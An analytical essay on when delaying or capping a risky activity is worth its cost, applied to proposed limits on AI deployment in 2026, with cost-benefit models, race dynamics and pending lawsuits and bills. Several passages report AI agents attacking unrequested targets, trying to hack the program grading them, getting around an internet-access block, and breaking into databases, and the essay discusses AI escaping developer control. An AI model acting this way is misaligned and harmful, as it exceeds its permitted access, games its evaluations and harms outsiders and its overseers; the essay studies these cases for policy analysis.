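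If she can withdraw permission later, she should give it at once. She then expects 1.34 in total, with 0.4 in the first year and 0.94 in the second, since she can stop the activity if the news is bad.

She should also permit the activity if operating it is the only way to learn anything. After waiting a year, she would know no more than she does today, so she would permit it then and gain only 0.4.

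| Can she withdraw permission? | How the truth comes out | Permit now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Through outside research | 0.8 | 0.94 | Wait |
| Yes | Through outside research | 1.34 | 0.94 | Permit |
| No | Only by operating | 0.8 | 0.4 | Permit |
| Yes | Only by operating | 1.34 | 0.4 | Permit |

The case for delay therefore depends on permission being hard to reverse and on people being able to learn about the danger without permitting the activity. When both conditions hold, delay can be justified at a much lower probability of hazard than a ban can. The activity fails the plain test only if that probability is above 10%, but waiting is better than permitting the activity if the probability is above about 5.3%.

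Waiting is also worthwhile only if the research has more than a 74% chance of revealing the truth within the year. The case for waiting is stronger if the activity would last longer. If it would run for ten years instead of two, the legislator could wait up to five years for an answer and still do better than by permitting it today, leaving aside any discount for later benefits.

Permission is rarely irrevocable in law, because a legislature can repeal what it has passed. The obstacles to withdrawing it are usually practical. For example, an altered organism may have spread, or a company may demand compensation for a plant it has built. If permission can be withdrawn at a cost, permitting the activity now is better than waiting for the research as long as that cost is below about $6.7 billion, or nearly seven years of the activity's benefits.

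Any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) distinguishes two more specific meanings. The economists' meaning concerns flexibility in later decisions, while the other concerns losses that are unlike any others, such as the extinction of a species. The second meaning affects how bad the disaster is, so it belongs in the figure of 10. The option value depends on whether the legislator can still change course after learning more.

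### When better science justifies acting sooner

The example adds up dollars and treats the activity as all or nothing. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) instead studies people who dislike risk and can choose how much of a possibly toxic product to consume. It focuses on dangers like asbestos and carbon emissions, where the damage depends on past as well as present exposure.

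In their model, people consume an amount c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. A fraction δ of the first amount remains toxic, and each toxic unit does damage x, which nobody knows at the start. People choose c₁, see the results of some research on x, and then choose c₂. They want to maximize the expected value of

u(c₁) + v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))

where u and v measure their well-being in the two periods.

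Gollier and colleagues compared two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects to learn more about it, and asked which should consume less in the first period. They found two opposing effects. The society that expects to learn more can adjust its later consumption to the danger, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to make sacrifices now. But its later exposure also depends on what researchers find, which makes its future more uncertain, and prudent people save more when the future is uncertain. In this model, they save by consuming less of the product today.

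The second effect is stronger when prudence is more than twice risk aversion:

−v‴ ÷ v″ > 2 × (−v″ ÷ v′)

The left side measures how strongly uncertainty makes people save, and −v″ ÷ v′ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as they get richer. For a common family of well-being functions, the condition is that relative risk aversion is below 1, which means that doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by less than half. In a simulation with a value of 0.5, better information reduced first-period consumption from 10 to 4. It made no difference at a value of 1 and increased consumption at 2, the value Weitzman used for climate change. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can use this condition with much confidence.

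They then added irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the toxic product faster than it decays. When prudence is high enough, irreversibility strengthens the case for early prevention. In the simulation with a value of 0.5, first-period consumption fell from 10 to less than 2. When prudence is too low, the two effects oppose each other, and the overall result may be more or less early prevention.

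This result concerns only how much *extra* prevention the prospect of research justifies. It is not a general argument against precaution, because a society that expected to learn nothing could still have good reason to consume less of a dangerous product.

Later work has not produced a much simpler rule. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) finds that only a restricted class of preferences favors early prevention whatever the research might show. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favorable to Arrow, Fisher and Henry, concluding that their effect holds more widely than economists had recognized but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. A legislator has a stronger case for delay if she can identify a specific choice that she would lose by going ahead.

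### When the restriction is hard to undo

The example also assumes that the legislator can lift the restriction as soon as the activity proves safe. But by then, the engineers who understand the technology may have found other work, and companies that sell an older product may lobby to keep the new one off the market. If a one-year ban has more than about a 15% chance of becoming permanent, its expected value falls below 0.8, and she should permit the activity now even though she could not withdraw permission later.

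Complying with a restriction can also require an irreversible investment. An OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis points out that some equipment, such as a fishing fleet, has only one use. If a regulator makes factories install expensive filters and the pollution then turns out to be harmless, the factories can't get their money back. The reason for waiting before building on a wilderness can therefore also be a reason for a government to wait before regulating.

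Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a government may do best to delay cutting emissions if scientists are learning fast and the climate is changing slowly, but should act early if scientists are learning slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. The text reports that in realistic models the irreversible damage usually matters more than the value of waiting, which supports a carbon tax in the near term.

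Delay can also kill people, for example when a legislator holds back a medicine that patients need. Preventing those deaths is part of the benefit she gives up in the first year, so the calculation already includes them. But if she gives extra weight to the victims of a disaster because nobody can bring them back, she has to give the same extra weight to the patients who die because of the delay.

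Some opportunities are lost by waiting. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking how far a similar action later could still bring similar benefits with similarly low risks. A vaccine that arrives after the epidemic, for example, could not bring similar benefits.

### Temporary bans, staged release and sunset clauses

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein advises regulators who know little about an irreversible harm to buy an "option" to prevent it later. His *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while people gather information. In the two-period example, the premium is the 0.4 that the legislator gives up in the first year.

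A temporary ban is the most direct way to keep the decision open while more is learned, but it is wasteful if nobody does the research. The law should therefore fund the studies and name the results that would end or extend the ban. Without the studies, legislators will face the same decision with the same evidence when the ban expires. The moratorium on recombinant DNA is a better model than a ban that only sets an end date, because scientists used the time to agree on safeguards.

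Sometimes people can learn more only by carrying out the activity. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. They think this is unusual for environmental dangers, which scientists can often study without the activity going ahead. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses genetically modified organisms to show that the case for delay can disappear when people can get the information only by making an irreversible commitment.

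A staged release may then be better than either waiting or full permission. Suppose that operating at a tenth of full scale for a year would reveal whether the activity is hazardous, but the legislator could never shut down that tenth. She would expect 0.04 in the first year and 0.94 in the second, minus 0.054 for the chance that the tenth proves hazardous and keeps running. The total is about 0.93, compared with 0.8 for full permission and 0.4 for waiting. A trial can also be worthwhile for an activity that fails the plain test. If the chance of hazard were 15%, full permission would lose an average of 0.5 a year, but the trial would still be worth about 0.67 over the two years.

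The value of a trial depends on how much a small one reveals, a relationship Fisher and Hanemann call the "information production function". Suppose the chance of learning the truth equals the share of the activity permitted, so that permitting a tenth of it gives a 10% chance. If the chance of hazard is 6%, the best first stage is then 87% of full scale, and it is worth only about 0.01 more than permitting everything.

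A small trial reveals even less about the risk of a rare disaster, unless inspectors can measure something more common, such as leaks or failed safeguards. Economists have used both kinds of learning in models of AI. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) favors faster adoption when people learn from use, while *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) favors a gradual start.

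A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that such laws have a long history and make up a significant part of what Congress considers. A sunset clause should reduce the danger that a temporary ban becomes permanent, because the ban's supporters have to win another vote to keep it.

The record of sunset laws is less encouraging. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive ones in 1976. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes the research on such laws as mixed and reports that several states later repealed or replaced theirs. Kysar (2011), a legal scholar who has studied expiring tax laws, doubts that sunset clauses usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, whether lawmakers renew a temporary law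 depends on how acceptable they find the permanent policy that would replace it, not on the temporary law itself. If so, a temporary ban could be renewed or lapse regardless of what researchers had learned in the meantime.

Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, who examine a smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois, identify two further drawbacks of temporary laws. People may have to adjust both when the law begins and when it ends, and lawmakers may take less care over a law they don't expect to last.

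It also matters whether a ban ends or continues if the legislature does nothing. At a 6% chance of hazard, the ban should lapse if nobody has learned anything new, because the activity is still worth 0.4 a year on average. At 15%, the ban should continue until someone produces evidence of safety, so an automatic end date would be a mistake.

The legislator could also put the end date on the permission instead of the ban. A license that expires after a year lets her stop the activity without passing a new law or breaking a promise to the company. If this makes permission easy to withdraw, the value of going ahead rises from 0.8 to 1.34, more than the value of waiting. But an organism that has already spread can't be recalled when the license expires, so for that kind of activity she would still have to wait for the research.

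## Whether the reasoning carries over to AI

Once a company publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy, so the model is as hard to recall as an organism that has spread. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. The case for waiting is therefore strongest before a company publishes the weights of a model that might be dangerous.

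AI also differs from colliders, chemicals and reactors in ways that might invalidate the analogy. Experts often give high probabilities of disaster, developers can change the risk, rivals may carry on if one country stops, and the benefits could be enormous. Each difference affects the case for a deployment cap, meaning a limit on releasing or using AI systems above a stated capability, scale or risk.

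### Probabilities too large to ignore

The estimates for AI are much higher than those for colliders. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* cites another 2022 survey in which AI experts gave a median of 10% for an existential disaster. All three are far above Buffon's cut-off, so the dispute is about how good the evidence is rather than whether to ignore tiny chances.

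The risk from a single model may be much smaller than the combined risk. If a hundred successive models shared a 3% risk equally, each would add a risk of about 1 in 3,300. A regulator who judged each release alone would then have the same problem as with Stefánsson's farm chemicals.

Better evidence is hard to get because AI systems have so many uses. Aviation regulators could assume that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, but nobody has a similar list for a general-purpose AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what these systems can do depends on how people prompt them and which tools and other software they connect to. Most risk-management standards for AI predate such systems, and scientists have no stable consensus about the risks.

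The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence. In the most serious, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

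The attack supports the claim that AI agents can cooperate in harmful behavior that nobody requested, but it doesn't show that they could cause a catastrophe. Amodei runs a competing company, so a legislator shouldn't rely on his word alone for the rest. But his forecast can be checked, because by September 2027 independent testers should be able to say whether any system has the abilities he described.

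The attack also shows that a cap on public release might not be enough, because OpenAI was testing these agents and customers were not using them. To prevent this kind of incident, a cap would have to cover companies' internal use of their most capable systems.

### Amodei's objection to the dice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do. He disagrees with the many people who discuss building AI as if it were "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A model's safeguards determine whether a criminal can use it to make a biological weapon. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the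 risks very small.

He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but the same is true of a nuclear reactor, and regulators still have to estimate how likely it is to melt down. They need a separate estimate for each way of building the system. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if a careless company is the first to build a very powerful AI and 0.5% if a careful one is. If the two are equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 2.75%. A licensing law that raised the chance of a careful winner to 90% would cut the risk to 0.95%. An effective ban would remove the rest, so the further reduction of 0.95 percentage points, not the full 2.75, has to justify the additional burdens of a ban.

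Amodei's own position depends on estimates too. He says his company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, so some level of risk must be too high for him. In 2025 he suggested a 25% chance of disaster. He also claims that good choices can make the risk very small, which is consistent with that estimate only if he thinks bad choices are fairly likely.

The objection is therefore a better argument for conditions than against restriction. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he does want to slow development down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk, which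 is the same argument for delay as in the two-period example.

### Why rivals might race at a loss

A country may also doubt that its restraint would achieve anything. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both countries suffer equally. Their expected results are

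first country = πV − (1 − π)D − I

second country = −(1 − π)D

where π is the probability that the system is safe, V is the value of the prize, D is each country's loss in a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. The term (1 − π)D is in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

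For example, suppose the prize is worth $500 billion, deployment costs $100 billion, and there is a 90% chance that it is safe. If it is not, each country loses $10 trillion. The country that deploys first can expect to lose $650 billion. The other can expect to lose $1 trillion, because it shares the danger and wins nothing. Each would therefore rather deploy first than let its rival do so, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

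On these figures, going first is better than going second if the prize is worth more than about $111 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only above about $1.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were twice as costly, the upper limit would rise to about $2.3 trillion, but the lower one would stay the same, so the greater harm wouldn't deter anyone.

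Believing that you are more careful than your rival makes the race worse. If one country thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, it has another reason to go first, worth a tenth of D, or $1 trillion. Tan cites Amodei as an example of this reasoning. Amodei denies that he means to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He says his company shows that careful practices are possible, and that competition for employees and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

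The race depends on each country being confident that the other will deploy if it waits. If a country knew that its rival would hold back, waiting would cost it nothing in the example and deploying would cost it $650 billion, so the size of the catastrophe would deter it. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled the decision to enter the race and found that mutual restraint can last when the cost of a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

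Inspections could therefore help, but Tan warns that they might set off a last-minute rush when a country learns that its rival is about to win. He also proposes that the winner share the prize. With the figures above, the loser would need to receive about 48% of it for the countries to wait as long as their joint interest requires.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race. The attack on Hugging Face is an early test. Afterwards, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. These responses count slightly against the prediction, though neither requires anyone to slow down.

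Whether capping a country's own AI companies reduces the danger depends on what their foreign rivals would do. Suppose the companies would create a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a less careful foreign rival would create an 8% risk if it took their place. Stopping the companies reduces the danger only if the chance that the rival takes their place is below 62.5%. If the rival is certain to do so, the restriction raises the risk from 5% to 8%, and r, the share of the risk removed in the formula from the cost-benefit view, is negative.

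Under the same model, she has a reason to restrict all the companies in her own country together. A company that slows down alone may just lose its place to another, but it needn't fear this if a cap applies to all of them. Amodei wants democratic governments to help companies coordinate in this way, and then to seek an agreement with China while keeping export controls.

### How much extinction risk growth could justify

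The economist Charles Jones asks what the benefits of AI would have to be worth. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. If g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of an average person's consumption, society should go on using the AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g

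In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Society should then not use the AI at all if the yearly risk is above about 1.7%.

Below that limit, v rises as people get richer, because their lives become more valuable and extra consumption matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on their relative risk aversion. If it is 1, so that doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and the yearly risk is 1%, society should use the AI for 40 years. People would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be 1 in 3. If relative risk aversion is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% total chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the yearly risks he uses, 1% and 2%.

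In his second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth instead of the usual 2%, or for unlimited consumption immediately. In two of the columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
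|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When relative risk aversion is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk of extinction. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they offset the years of life that extinction would take away. Placing more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, since many future generations would live longer.

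The AI experts' median estimate of 3% falls between the first column's figures for risk aversion of 2 and 3, so two legislators who accepted that estimate could disagree about AI just because they valued extra wealth differently. Jones's cut-offs are also a poor guide to a temporary cap, because they are based on a choice between using AI and never using it, while a short delay gives up only a small part of the benefits. He notes that waiting may be best while people can still make AI safer.

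### How long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom studies the length of the delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Without it, he assumes, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeds, it might cure aging and give them 1,400. Launching it immediately, instead of never, increases their life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

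(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any x below about 97%.

When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, the best delay is usually much shorter than a decade and often zero. An early launch is favored both when safety research is very fast, because it is soon finished, and when it is very slow, because waiting for it achieves little. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most in the months after they first have a complete system to study, so under many assumptions he would move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

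His assumptions make short delays look more harmful than they are. In the basic model, 1 in 40 people die every year before the launch. But he also says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 1 in 130 of the world's population a year. With no discount for later years of life, waiting a year at the model's death rate is worthwhile only if it reduces a 10% risk to below about 7.8%. At the actual death rate, reducing it to 9.4% would be enough.

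Bostrom also counts only people already alive. In a forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the aim of reducing extinction risk for its own sake, and that the best timing depends on other factors too. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom and Amodei favor an acceleration of AI that he calls "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. Haggstrom is 58 and, on Bostrom's account, should gain more than most people from an early launch, but he fears AI will kill him before he is 65.

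Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work could move into secret or military programs, or computing power could build up and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump when the pause ends. He stresses that his models don't imply any particular policy, though they give some support to a short cap on deployment over a long ban on research. But the attack on Hugging Face weakens the case for hurrying to the point of deployment, since AI agents can evidently harm outsiders while their developers are still testing them.

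Acemoglu and Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion with a model in which different industries adopt a new technology while society learns about its dangers. In the model, adoption should usually start slowly and then speed up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because more is at stake if it goes wrong. Companies adopt it too fast when they don't bear all the damage, and a single rule for every industry usually can't fully correct this. Quartz describes their preferred policy as a tax combined with limits on particular uses.

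Joshua Gans (2024) sees a case for adopting AI faster if people can discover its harms only by using it, especially if they can later stop. This argument is plausible for bias in hiring software or students' dependence on chatbots, but much less persuasive for a loss of control over AI, because the first clear evidence from use might be the catastrophe itself. In other work, Gans concludes that the best regulation depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits, and recommends rules that governments can adapt as they learn.

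### Has anyone agreed to this, and who would pay?

There has been no vote on the risk among everyone who would bear it. Chatbot users agree to terms of service, but that is hardly consent to a risk of catastrophe, and people who don't use AI haven't agreed to anything. Amodei says that society must help decide how people use the technology, and that slowing down would leave more time for public debate.

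People would probably still disagree after a long debate. In Bostrom's model, the old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they can't wait. In Jones's model, poor people have reason to accept larger gambles than rich people do, because extra consumption matters more to them. An ex ante contractualist might think this justifies going ahead, but only if the cures and the wealth would reach the people exposed to the risk. A "windfall clause", a binding promise to share extraordinary profits from AI, could help ensure this. Tan recommends one because it would weaken the race, but it would also help meet Hansson's condition that a system of risk-taking must work to each person's advantage.

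As with other risks larger than a company's assets, liability could cover only the smaller disasters. In Tan's model, the country that deploys first would have to face a penalty of twice D, or $20 trillion in the example, before it took full account of both countries' losses. He accepts that nobody could put up so much money, so he proposes a smaller deposit that a developer would pay in advance and forfeit if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. The developer would lose the money even if no harm followed, so the deposit amounts to a licence condition with a large fine attached. It could work before a catastrophe, whereas ordinary damages would come too late.

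### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. For example, banks and hospitals could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers find them, and governments could collect reports of AI incidents. Restrictions, by contrast, require sacrifices, often from people who gain little in return. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of a limit on releasing open models. A government would have to persuade the people who benefit from those models to give them up because of a speculative risk.

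Resilience reduces the size of the loss, while a cap reduces its probability. If better defenses cut the loss in the invented case by 90%, the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the case for a ban would be much weaker. Resilience is therefore a good answer to cyberattacks and other disasters that most people would survive, but it doesn't help if nobody is left to recover. Defenses also take time to build, which a temporary cap could provide.

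### What each view needs before it supports a cap

On the cost-benefit view, a cap has to reduce the total risk, after allowing for what rivals do, by enough to justify the delay. Suppose a one-year cap would cost $1 trillion, and extinction would mean the loss of eight billion lives valued at $5 million each, or $40,000 trillion. The cap would need to lower the probability of extinction by only 1 in 40,000, less than a hundredth of the superforecasters' estimate. But if the delay held up treatments that would have saved 10 million people, the cap would need to lower the probability by about a third of that estimate. The case for a cap therefore depends more on whether it would reduce the risk at all, and on how many people would die because of the delay, than on whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%.

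A legislator who takes the precautionary view must identify a credible route to catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face makes one route more credible than it was. She must also argue that the cap would not create a comparable danger, such as a less careful country taking the lead, and that society could bear the losses if the threat turned out to be imaginary. Both claims are easier to defend for a short cap on the most capable systems than for an indefinite ban. The cap should also apply to the combined risk from all developers.

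The rights view supports a cap if companies are exposing people to a serious risk without their consent and without giving them a fair share of the benefits. At least for someone who follows Nozick, it supports a cap aimed at loss of control more strongly than one aimed at misuse. A system that might escape control resembles an experiment that could go wrong by itself, while misuse depends on someone else's later decision to do wrong, and Nozick did not accept the possibility of such a decision as a reason for restraint in advance.

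Supporters of the evidence-threshold view will want stronger evidence than one alarming incident and disputed estimates. They could still accept a law that imposes a cap only when independent evaluators find a specified ability, such as taking over large numbers of computers without human help. The law would have to trigger the cap well before a system could do catastrophic damage, because it would be useless once an AI had escaped its developers' control.

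## Limits on AI deployment now proposed or in force

At the start of December 2026, most of the limits on AI under debate were not yet binding. They were requests to judges, bills, proposals, and companies' promises about their own conduct. The table lists the main ones.

| Limit | Trigger | Who has to show what | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco suit (no ruling by 13 November) | Any model more capable than the company's best current one | The plaintiffs, that the companies are acting unlawfully | The plaintiffs want it to last until the technology is under control |
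| Florida's motion against OpenAI (pending on 12 November) | Any new OpenAI model | Florida, to get the order; then OpenAI, to get an outside body's approval | When the case ends |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI (filed in October) | Models that improve themselves | The states, to get the order; then OpenAI, that the models share human values | When OpenAI can ensure that they do |
| Sanders–Casar bill (introduced in September) | Superintelligence and, for now, all advanced AI development | Nobody | The pause ends once federal rules exist; the ban is permanent |
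| Amodei's waiting period (proposed on 30 November) | A model much more capable than earlier ones | Nobody, unless an agency wants to extend it | After 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI's pause (announced on 25 September) | An agent that got around a block on internet access | OpenAI, to its own satisfaction | When OpenAI trusts its new safeguards |
| EU AI Act (in force) | A model with "systemic risk" | The European Commission, that a restriction is necessary and appropriate | No set date |

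### Asking judges for a freeze

According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), the San Francisco plaintiffs want an immediate injunction against any system more capable than each company's best current model. The companies could keep selling their existing systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. They include recursive self-improvement (using AI to build the next generation of AI), deploying systems that hack outsiders' computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

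Some of the plaintiffs' evidence concerns what AI agents have already done. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* mentions attacks on private companies, break-ins at government databases and a false police report. The rest comes largely from the defendants' leaders. Besides Amodei's 25%, the plaintiffs quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

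Companies don't usually exaggerate the dangers of what they sell, so these statements deserve some weight, but they are weak evidence for this particular order. Altman added that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Amodei's figure covers more than the next model. Anthropic's filing concerns how large a disaster could be, not how likely it is. Companies also tend to list every danger they can think of in such filings, since investors can sue over an omission.

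The incidents may be more useful to a judge. Courts usually require likely harm before they issue an injunction, but the plaintiffs also accuse the companies of violating California's policy against unauthorized access to computers, and a judge could rule on past attacks without estimating the chance of extinction. According to Athrappully, the plaintiffs cite a state law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. But proof of past break-ins would most naturally support an order to make testing more secure, and a freeze on every new ability needs a further argument.

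No defendant had responded and no court had ruled by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. One likely defense is that elected officials, not judges, should make this decision. OpenAI raised that defense against an earlier suit in Hawaii, whose plaintiff wanted a court to halt deployment until OpenAI had shown that its systems were safe. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes that suit.

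Other plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI arm, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI development. Companies therefore risk being sued whether they race or agree among themselves not to. A law requiring all of them to slow down would largely remove that problem.

### Florida and the eight states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed his motion on 28 September. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that, besides the rule on new models, the orders he wants include bans on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and on misrepresenting its safety.

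Much of Uthmeier's evidence comes from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that the motion cites the company's accounts of its agents' misbehavior. It also quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Altman had also told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that Uthmeier argued the defendants had in effect endorsed the injunction he requested.

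An order against one company would go too far. OpenAI wants rules for the entire industry, and restricting one company might only move the work to its rivals. Using a company's disclosures against it also gives the next company that discovers a dangerous incident a reason to keep quiet. A law requiring companies to report such incidents would reduce this problem.

A Florida judge probably also lacks the power to stop OpenAI from training a model elsewhere, because the state law that Uthmeier relies on provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back.

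The eight states' evidence doesn't match the order they want. They mainly allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to the Hindustan Times. Even if a judge accepted all of this, it would be almost no help in deciding whether a self-improving model would be dangerous.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

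A permanent ban on superintelligent AI would be a strict form of the precautionary view, because nobody would have to show that a particular system was dangerous. But it would be hard to tell when a system had become superintelligent. Some AI systems are already better than people at many parts of programming, so the ban would need a list of the abilities that count and a way to test them. A developer might also learn that a model was superintelligent only after building it, which would be too late if building it was itself dangerous.

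The pause avoids this by stopping development earlier, but it has no end date. If Congress never agreed on the regulations, the pause would last forever, and people who wanted a permanent ban on all advanced AI would have a reason to block any agreement. Sanders and Casar could reduce this risk by setting a date on which Congress had to vote again.

The bill had not become law by the end of November. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

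### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants a law that applies only to frontier AI companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes his five principles. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block its training, use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, much as supervisors do at banks. The other two principles are a waiting period and capability thresholds.

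During the waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, though safety work would be exempt. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.

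To illustrate how the control rod would work, suppose a company needs 180 days to build its next model without help from its newest one. It works at that pace during the wait, then uses the newest model to finish the remaining work faster. The table shows how many days the company takes in total.

| Days needed with the newest model's help throughout | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
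|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| 30 | 30 | 42 | 80 | 105 |
| 10 | 10 | 23 | 67 | 95 |

A 90-day wait makes development take 1.5 times as long in the first row and more than nine times as long in the last. It therefore restrains a company most when AI has made research extremely fast, which is when people would have the least time to notice a problem. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which would put Anthropic roughly in the first row now.

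Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait, as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he is nearly speechless at how inadequate this is. In his hypothetical scenario, dangerous AI is six generations away once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

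The exemption for safety work could weaken even the longer wait. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it safer but also more useful for research. Inspectors would have to judge an experiment's likely results, not just the company's stated reason for it.

### Too weak, or written for the incumbents

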